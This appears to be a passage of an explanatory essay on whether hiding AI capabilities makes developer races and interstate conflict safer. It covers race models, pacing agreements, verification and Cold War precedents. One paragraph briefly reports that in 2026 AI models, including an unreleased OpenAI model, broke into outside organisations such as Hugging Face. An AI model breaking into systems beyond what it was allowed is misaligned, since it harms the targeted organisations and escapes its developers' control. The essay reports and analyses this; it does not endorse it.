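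Low enmity matters here because a rival that doesn't much mind losing is easily deterred from trying to overtake, so a leader that knows how far ahead it is can afford to be more careful. Halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level when information is public, up to the maximum, but raises it by only a third when information is private. If *e* were 1 and μ still 0.5, the risk would be 83% whether information was public or private.

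Armstrong and colleagues called their result an information hazard. They suggested that outsiders encourage teams to share what they know about capabilities when μ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### When luck also decides the winner

The 2013 result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an essay from 2018, compares this rule to a cliff, because a team that is just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety. Its rival can then do the same, until neither has any safety left. Teams that don't know each other's capabilities are safer because they can't tell when a small cut in safety would change who wins. But real research involves luck, so a small cut would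 only slightly change a team's chance of winning, even if every team knew everything about the others.

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck with a contest function, a formula that converts scores into chances of winning. They kept the rest of the basic model and studied two states:

*chance of winning = exp(m × own score) / (exp(m × own score) + exp(m × rival's score))*

The number *m* measures decisiveness, or how much a lead in the score affects who wins. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

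Consider two equal states that know they are equal, which is the most dangerous situation in the 2013 model. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by *ε × m/4*, so it gains *ε × se × m/4* and loses *ε/2*. The two balance when:

*s = 2/(me)*

With *e* = 0.9, both states choose complete safety if *m* is 2, but their safety level falls to 37% at *m* = 6 and 11% at *m* = 20. A state that knows its rival is equally capable has little reason to sacrifice safety if luck will probably decide the race.

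Revealing capabilities leads closely matched states to cut safety in order to win, but leads states that are far apart to compete less. A state too far behind to catch up can see that cutting safety won't help, and the leader can take precautions without losing its lead. If capabilities are hidden, a weak state doesn't know how far behind it is and may gamble on catching up. That gamble is more dangerous for everyone when luck affects the outcome, because a weak state that neglected safety sometimes wins.

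Which effect is larger depends on *m*. For *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that private information is riskier than public information when *m* is below about 6, and less risky when *m* is above that. When *m* is close to zero, everyone is safe whatever they know. Having no information is never riskier than having private information.

When *m* is 6, luck already matters fairly little. The average gap between the two states' capabilities is 0.48. If both states were equally careful, one with that lead would win 95% of the time, while one with a lead of 0.1 would win only 65% of the time. Public information therefore becomes the riskier kind in this example only once a state with a typical lead is almost sure to win. Other values of *e* and μ would move the switching point.

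Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate rising decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work and spent far more on it. It later conducted the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, so enmity had risen too.

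The other historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use are weaker evidence. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting a similar rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues count both as cases with a small gap, but South Africa was never close to the American or Soviet nuclear programmes. Launch dates and numbers of weapons also don't measure how much safety anyone gave up.

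### Which assumptions fit AI in 2026

Both models have a single prize. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) disputes the US government's picture of a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", since the United States and China are not following the same path. Developers in second or third place also earn money from their models, so coming first is less valuable and they are less tempted to cut corners. But some people in the industry expect the first AI that can take over AI research to give its owner a permanent lead. If a company's leaders believe this, they may race for a single prize even if none exists.

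The assumption that only the winner of a race can cause a disaster fits badly with recent events. In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into outside organisations, without any of these companies having to win first. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a version of the race in which the loser's safety also counts. The risk was higher in this version, whatever the states knew about each other's capabilities, because each state bore only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

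Real developers also release new AI systems every few months and can react to what others have done, whereas in both models they make one choice and then wait for the result. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that a static race leaves out what rivals can observe along the way.

The safest column in the table describes teams that don't know even their own capabilities, which is no longer realistic. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption in 2013 by arguing that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. A company in 2026 still can't be sure how to build AI far beyond human ability, but it constantly tests its own models. Secrecy can hide those results only from competitors, so the realistic choice is between private and public information.

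In practice, developers can see only part of a rival's capabilities. They can buy access to its released model and test it, but they can't test its internal one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this limit in a newer theoretical model, in which rivals can observe a company's capabilities only after a delay. A company may know how capable its competitor was three months ago but not who is ahead today.

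The model's least realistic assumption may be that everyone knows the range of possible capabilities and how likely each value is. Teams in the model may be uncertain, but their beliefs are never biased. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* argues that the true state of competition between the United States and China is rarely visible until an event exposes it. Its example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which in January 2025 revealed a much narrower gap than people had assumed.

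Mistaken beliefs can remove the advantage of secrecy. In the 2013 model, a leader who is a full point ahead when *e* is 1 would choose complete safety if it knew the size of its lead. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.2, it cuts its safety to 0.2 and accepts an unnecessary 80% risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall a similar case, in which Albert Einstein expressed regret about the atomic bomb and said he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

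Disclosure doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs either. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants had to judge whether technical claims by a Chinese AI programme and an American company were true. A company that wants investors may exaggerate its lead, and its rivals may respond to the exaggeration. A press release is not public information in the sense the models use, which is knowledge that everyone has and can trust.

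### How decisive the AI race is

The two models give very different risks in a close race. Suppose complete safety delays a developer by six months, so that one point of score equals six months of progress, and that a competitor is one month behind. With *e* = 1 and both developers fully informed, the leader in the 2013 model keeps a safety level of only 0.17, which means an 83% risk of disaster. If *m* is 2, the contest function gives a risk of about 4%. Neither number is a forecast, but the gap between them shows that the models can settle little without an estimate of *m*.

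Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology or confident about the remaining steps. By that standard, the race to build a slightly better language model is probably quite decisive, because developers know which methods work and a shortage of chips can hold a competitor back for years. The race to build AI far beyond human ability may be less decisive, since it could depend on an idea nobody has had yet.

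They recommended making capabilities public in the early, uncertain stages of research and thought it safer to keep them private near the end. In 2023 they described expectations of imminent human-level AI as media hype and cited experts who thought it decades away. By late 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow, which makes it harder to be confident that AI is still at an early stage. Their model may therefore support disclosure less now than it did when they published it.

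The benefit of discovering a large gap also depends on how the laggard responds. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard waits to use a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. A capable and very hostile laggard may not wait. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in their summary for general readers, warned against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

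### Models and experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent models mostly assume that rivals know the same things, so they can't be used to test whether hiding capabilities makes a race safer. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give both countries the same information about the benefits and risks of speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study the number of firms and their resources, and find that when there are more firms, the industry puts a larger share of its effort into speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper, separates the wish to win from other reasons to hurry, including impatience and the fact that a developer doesn't bear all the harm it causes. Hiding capabilities would probably have little effect on those other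 reasons.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim that luck makes races safer. In its model, two states choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of losing control of it, or to pause. The model uses a contest function with a number, σ (sigma), that is larger when the outcome is less certain. Assume that the states are equally capable and the loser of a safe race gets nothing. By the paper's formulas, if σ is 0.1, neither state gains by breaking a joint pause only if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If σ is 0.2, that threshold falls to 0.8 times.

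Both states in this model know how far apart they are. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the gap would also make a pause easier to sustain, in line with the 2013 result, but they haven't worked this out. One reason to doubt it is that Emery-Xu found that hidden capabilities raise the risk when luck plays a large part.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closest to an experimental test. The analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The player who finished ahead won a prize but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%,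 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Both preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, players responded to what they could see of their rival. When a player was level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

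These results suggest that seeing a rival move ahead can make people reckless, which is consistent with the 2013 model. But seeing a rival play safe also made players more likely to switch to safe development, and secrecy would hide a rival's caution too. The game also gave players who were behind unusually little to lose by gambling. A player who stayed behind could never suffer the setback, and a player's setback didn't harm the opponent, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model harms everyone.

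The opponents in every pair could see each other's progress, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if they couldn't. A direct test would hide the opponent's progress from a random half of the pairs and compare their choices with those of the other half. No published experiment seems to have done this.

Running the test on AI models would be cheaper, but the results might not carry over to people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same race. The models responded very differently to opponents and to falling behind, and some could recite the rules but lost track of the score. Giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later choices, even under the same rules.

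## Why hidden progress makes agreed restraint harder

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Each company would have to keep its promise for months or years while only partly able to see whether the others were keeping theirs.

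The one-off race models can't describe such an agreement, because developers in them never respond to one another. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in 2026 in which firms act over time and react to what they learn. In both, two firms earn profits from AI until a disaster ends the profits of both for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, for example in this way:

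*profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)*

### Stopping when each firm sees the other at once

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and they can't restart. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped.

Suppose that another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 5% if its rival made no further progress, and carries a 3% risk of disaster. The firm gains by continuing. Once the risk reaches 5% a month, it no longer gains by continuing, even if its rival makes no further progress. Neither firm goes beyond that point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue either. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and both prefer that to racing on. The same argument works for more than two firms.

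In the profit formula above, continuing raises profits at the rate α. If α is 0.5, and the risk starts at 0.1 per unit of time and grows at a rate of 0.4, both firms stop after *ln(0.5/0.1)/0.4* ≈ 4 units of time.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until then it keeps advancing, which lowers the stopped firm's profits and exposes both firms to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh study this with a constant risk λ (lambda) that is already higher than α, so both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other. Stopping first is better than racing forever only if the average delay is shorter than:

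*(λ − α + β) / (rα)*

Here *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits. With the paper's illustrative values (α = 0.5, β = 0.25, *r* = 0.1 and λ = 1), the limit is 15 units of time. A firm that now earns 1 per unit of time values a joint stop at 10 and an endless race at 1.2. If it stopped and its rival never noticed, its future profits would be worth 0.7.

Fifteen units is a long time in this example, because a race leads to disaster after one unit on average. A firm would still gamble on a rival that will probably notice too late, since a safe outcome is worth much more than a race. If λ were 0.6, the limit would be seven units.

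When the average delay in news exceeds the limit, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes, because neither gains by stopping first. But they could also stop together.

In this example, faster news rules out the endless race but creates a smaller problem. Each firm would rather stop second, because it earns more while it waits, so both may continue past the point where they would have stopped if each could see what the other was doing. Once the delay in news is short enough, shortening it further reduces the average overshoot roughly in proportion.

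### Three levels of trust

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever happened. *Racing to Ruin* calls a firm rational if it would stop when that was in its interest, and asks how likely each firm must think it is that the other is rational. The same illustrative values and an average delay of two units give these results:

| Chance that the rival is rational, in each firm's view | What rational firms do |
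|---|---|
| Below 9% | They race forever, and disaster is certain. |
| 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once or both race forever. |
| Above 17% | They may both stop at once. How often they can race forever falls as the chance rises: at 50%, two rational firms do so at most 4% of the time. |

When trust is low, a firm that stops will probably get no response. At the middle level of trust, a firm will stop if it expects its rival to stop at the same time, but it won't stop first. At the highest level, it is willing to stop first. The percentages are small because racing in this example is nearly suicidal. If λ were 0.6, rational firms would race forever unless each put the chance at 38% or more.

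When firms learn sooner whether a rival has stopped, a firm that stops first benefits, because a rational rival follows sooner. But if the firms plan to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to carry on a little longer to check that the other has really stopped. Faster news means this check takes less time, so the temptation grows and the plan can collapse.

Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8.3%. If news takes three units of time to arrive on average, the firms can stop together. If the average delay falls to one unit, they always race forever. If it falls to half a unit, a firm gains by stopping first and an endless race is no longer certain, although two rational firms could still race forever up to 89% of the time. A modest gain in transparency can therefore do harm, and a larger gain can partly undo it. In this example, that happens only if each firm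 puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Below about 5%, the firms race forever no matter how quickly news arrives.

### A promise to go no faster than safety

Most of the 2026 proposals ask developers to slow down rather than stop for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can each choose any development speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety, meaning safety research and society's preparations, improves at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. Both firms face a risk of disaster if the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety. They avoid that risk if both move at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

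Each firm sees its rival's models only after a disclosure lag *L*, the time between developing a model and releasing it. A firm that secretly breaks the promise can race for a time *L* before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but it can't catch up because neither firm can go faster than 1. The cheater keeps a lead of *L(1 − g)* until disaster strikes.

If the risk is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, whether the promise holds depends on three values, measured against a firm's current profit:

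- Both firms pace: *P = 1/(r − g(α − β))*
- Both firms race: *1/b*, where *b = r − α + β + λ*
- One firm races and the other never reacts: *1/a*, where *a = r − α + βg + λ*

A firm that breaks the promise gets something between the last two values, depending on how long its rival takes to notice:

*value of breaking the promise = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × exp(−aL)*

With no lag this equals *1/b*, because the rival starts racing at once. As the lag grows, it approaches *1/a*. The promise holds if breaking it is worth no more than *P*, which means that the lag must not exceed:

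*L\* = (1/a) × ln[(1/a − 1/b) / (1/a − P)]*

Proposition 4 of the paper distinguishes three cases. The middle column works them out for α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3:

| Constant risk λ | In the example | Can the firms sustain pacing? |
|---|---|---|
| Below *(1 − g)(α − β)* | Below 0.10 | No, however short the lag |
| From there to just below *(1 − g)α* | 0.10 to just below 0.25 | Only if the lag is no longer than L\* |
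| *(1 − g)α* or more | 0.25 or more | Yes, however long the lag |

If both firms do better in a race than by pacing, neither has a reason to hold back. If the danger is great enough, a firm would not race even if its rival never found out. Secrecy matters between these extremes, where both firms prefer pacing but each would cheat if it could hide it for long enough.

The proposition also covers risks that grow as AI gets further ahead of safety, if λ is replaced with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make a race equally valuable. The middle case then also requires the risk to stay below *(1 − g)α*, however far ahead AI gets.

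In the example *P* is 5, and the threshold for the lag rises steeply with the risk:

| Risk λ | Both race (1/b) | One races unanswered (1/a) | Longest lag that sustains pacing (L\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 14.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 4.6 |

At λ = 0.15, for instance, breaking the promise is worth 10 − 6 × exp(−0.1L), where L is the lag. With a lag of one unit, that is 4.6, which is less than the 5 a firm gets by keeping the promise. With a lag of three units, it is 5.6, so the firm cheats. These numbers illustrate the paper's formula and are not estimates for real AI companies, so the units can't be converted into months.

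When the danger is greater, the promise can hold under more secrecy because racing is less attractive. Faster safety research has a similar effect. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.6 at λ = 0.15, the longest tolerable lag would rise from 1.8 to 4.2 units. A short lag doesn't guarantee restraint, though. Whatever the lag, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race because neither wants to slow down alone.

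### How well the model fits AI companies

The model assumes two equal firms, but several companies in at least two countries now build frontier AI. Two American companies that had both kept a promise to each other could still abandon it because a third developer was catching up.

In the example, both firms also know the risk. Real companies disagree about it, and disclosure alone would not settle that disagreement. A company in the example that estimated λ at 0.08 would refuse to pace even if it could see everything its rival did.

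The least realistic assumption is that internal models pose no danger until their developer releases them. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If a secret race can end in disaster before it earns any extra profit, cheating is less attractive than this assumption suggests. But the public may then face the danger before anyone outside the company knows.

In the model, internal AI systems also earn their developer nothing before release. In reality, companies use them to speed up their own research, so a cheater's lead could grow faster than *L(1 − g)*. That would make cheating more attractive and shorten the tolerable lag. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to keep the promise.

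The lag in the model applies to capabilities, so a company could shorten it without revealing its techniques.

### Why this does not contradict the earlier race models

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's capability often raises the risk, because a developer that sees a rival close behind can cut its precautions without facing any later response. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can also use this information to check whether its rival has kept a promise. If a firm races, it can expect its rival to race too after finding out, which makes holding back worthwhile. Hiding progress delays the rival's response and so weakens the deterrent.

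Both effects could occur at once. News that two companies are nearly level may tempt each to cut safety work if they have made no promise to slow down, but if they have, it can reassure each that the other has not pulled ahead. It may therefore be safer for rivals to agree on restraint before they show each other their internal AI systems, or at the same time. Neither model of these effects tests that order directly.

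### The calls to pace AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, according to Fortune (2026). By early September both companies had announced pauses in training, and some people in the industry credited the letter.

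The letter did not define pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers create AI above a specified level of capability. IFP suggests setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power into making AI safer or spreading existing AI. Rivals could check a limit on capability by testing a model if they had access to it, but they would find it much harder to see how a company was using its staff and chips.

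*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh similarly argue that an evaluator who reports on internal progress shortens the lag and lets firms sustain pacing in more circumstances. This works only if the findings reach the rival deciding whether to keep its own promise.

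Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he endorsed no specific policy. American companies may also be unable to make a formal agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support.

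Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Statements like these give each side reason to suspect, in the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, that the other would never stop.

Whether more openness could help the two countries depends on what each wants. In the situation Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will exploit its restraint, so evidence that a rival has paused is valuable. In "Preemption", each state would race even if it were sure that the other had paused, so the same evidence would not change its choice. Trump's remark fits Preemption better, although a leader may overstate his determination to race in order to strengthen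 his negotiating position.

Even governments willing to limit the speed of AI progress would struggle to verify that others were complying. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* contrasts such a limit with Cold War limits on missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

### What outsiders can check about Anthropic's training delay

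On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described Anthropic's voluntary steps. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted the time to protect its weights and improve alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

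Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on its rivals delaying too. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that moves first gambles that its rival will notice and follow. Anthropic is risking much less, because it plans to resume in January whatever others do, and it benefits from better protection against theft even if they don't follow.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The best public evidence for the delay is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, which said the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something. But outsiders can't use the prospectus to confirm the dates or judge whether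 Anthropic would have been ready to train in November.

Outside evaluators could provide better evidence. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but left before training was originally due to start. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Secrecy about techniques can therefore make it harder to verify a company's promises about its conduct.

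Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Alignment and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which projects count. A breach would be even harder for a rival to detect than an early start to training, because the model would already exist and Anthropic's staff would have legitimate reasons to use it.

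Customers can see when a company holds back a release, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September (listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Outsiders have to wait much longer to find out whether a company has kept a promise about training, because the developer has to finish and test the model before releasing it. If OpenAI wanted to slow down only for as long as Anthropic did, it might have to wait for Anthropic's next model to look for signs of cheating, and the release date alone would not show when training had begun.

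## How secrecy feeds mistrust and can lead to war

A company that can't tell whether a competitor has kept its promise to slow down may speed up again. A government in the same position can also build weapons, make threats or attack. Long before modern AI, political scientists worked out how hidden military strength can lead to war, often with nuclear weapons in mind. Nobody has fought a war over an AI programme, so most of the evidence comes from theory and the Cold War.

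### Planning for the worst

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether others can tell weapons meant for attack from weapons meant for defence:

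| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't tell the weapons apart | Most dangerous, because frightened states arm and gain by striking first | States alarm one another, but all of them can usually be safe at once |
| Others can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggressors may still attack | Safest |

Secrecy makes it harder for states to tell defensive programmes from offensive ones. A state that hides a purely defensive programme can't show that it is defensive, so its rivals have to plan for the most dangerous programme it might have.

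AI systems that find software flaws seem to give attackers the advantage and make it hard to tell preparations for attack from defense. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to repair their software, but an attacker could use the same model to break in. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage against power grids and water systems, where operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years. A foreign government that learns of such a model still doesn't know how its owner plans to use it.

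Political scientist Randall Schweller objected in 1996 that theories of this kind leave out states that really are aggressive. If a state is preparing to attack, its neighbours are right to be afraid, and a clearer view of its programme would confirm their fears. Openness calms neighbours only if the truth is less alarming than what they had imagined.

### Misjudging a rival's strength

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so two states that agreed on who would win should prefer a deal. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason states sometimes fail to reach a deal is that each has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff. A strong state can't convince its rival just by claiming to be strong, because a weak state would claim the same, and revealing proof might help the rival prepare.

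Fearon's examples include the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders expected to win easily, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. If Japan had explained its plans to correct the Russians' mistake, it would have spoiled the plans.

Suppose states A and B are in a dispute over something worth 100 points, and a war would do 10 points of damage to each of them. B may have a secret military AI system. A would win a war 70% of the time if B doesn't have the system, but only 30% of the time if it does. B would therefore give up as many as 80 points to avoid a war without the system, but only 40 with it.

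A can safely demand 40 points, or it can demand 80 and risk a war that would be worth only *0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20* points to it. If *q* is the chance that B has the system, A does better with the higher demand when:

*80(1 − q) + 20q > 40, so q < 2/3*

If *q* is 30%, A demands 80 and there is a 30% chance of war. If A could see whether B had the system, it would choose the right demand each time and avoid war.

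Robert Powell objected in 2006 that hidden strength explains short wars better than long ones, because armies soon learn each other's strength by fighting. Jonathan Kirshner had pointed out in 2000 that experts often disagree about who would win even when they have the same information. Kirshner's objection is especially relevant to AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. Pruet and colleagues explain that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly but succeed with enough computing power, so even a government that has an accurate test score for a rival's model may underestimate that model.

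A government may also misjudge its own strength. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could enter a confrontation without realising that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

### Why states arm in secret

Fearon took it as given that states are uncertain about each other's strength. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori explained why states would create this uncertainty even though it raises the risk of war. In their model, states decide how heavily to arm before they bargain, and a state that armed predictably could do better by surprising its rival.

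In the example, suppose that B can build the AI system for 10 points. If A were sure that B had not built it, A would demand 80 points and leave B with 20. B could do better by secretly building the system and fighting, which would give it an average of 50 after all costs. If A were sure that B had built it, A would demand only 40, and B could save 10 points by not building it after all. A therefore can't be sure either way. In equilibrium B builds the system two-thirds of the time, A makes the higher demand a quarter of the time, and they go to war when both happen:

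*2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17%*

If A could see what B had built, B would always build the system and A would always make the lower demand. Openness would prevent the war in this example, but it would lead to more arms.

The argument that secrecy can lead to war applies only to arms that a state can hide. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres. But a state could hide a military AI system inside a data centre that everyone can see.

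### Attacking before it is too late

States launch preventive attacks to stop other states from becoming stronger. A deal might satisfy both sides today, but the rising state can't guarantee that it won't demand more once it is stronger. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a state that may be developing nuclear weapons while a rival gets only imperfect intelligence on its progress. The rival can tolerate an early programme, because an attack is costly and the programme may fail. It has most reason to attack when it believes the weapon is nearly finished. Poor intelligence can lead it to wait too long, or to attack a programme that was making no progress.

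In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it feared weapons that Iraq no longer had. Saddam Hussein later told an American interrogator that he had worried about showing Iran how weak he was. He had been ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran, and that ambiguity helped persuade the United States to attack.

States have also held back. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

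Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over apparently harmless research. They cite a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND on preventive attack for this last point. But they don't rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

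On this account, secrecy can also lower the risk of war, since leaders who never hear of a breakthrough have no reason to attack over it. But if they learned of it late, through a spy or a leak, they would have less time to check whether it was real.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that it was also building intercontinental missiles much faster than they were. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. US intelligence estimates fell sharply as the evidence improved:

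| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| 1958 | 500 by about 1962 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Actual number in 1961, by later accounts | About 4 |

The case fits the security dilemma well. The United States sped up its missile programme and later settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, even though the gap had turned out to be in its favour. The case also fits Fearon's account of bluffing, because Khrushchev was hiding weakness. But neither side launched a preventive attack.

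Secrecy was not the only cause of the overestimate. In 1960 the US Air Force, which stood to get most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimate of Soviet missiles, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Photographs from U-2 spy planes gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt the missile gap, but he couldn't show them to the public without revealing the flights.

Better information ended American fears that the Soviet Union had more missiles, but it did not reassure Soviet leaders. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he was partly trying to make up for the weakness that Gilpatric had exposed.

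### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought that states would trust one another only if each could see what the others were doing. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and they refused. On 9 June 1950 he published an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world" in which information and people could move freely between countries. The letter got little response, and the Korean War began 16 days later.

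In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, and Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. States signed an Open Skies treaty only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The missile gap suggests why the Soviet Union would have refused. Openness would have hurt it more than the United States, because its secrecy hid how far behind it was. A government whose AI is behind would have the same reason to refuse inspections today.

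Openness would also reveal less about AI than about missiles, because AI systems are opaque. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) considers this opacity a lasting feature of such systems. Even if a state opened its laboratories, its rival could remain unsure how the state's AI would behave in a war.

### Secrets that kept a crisis calm

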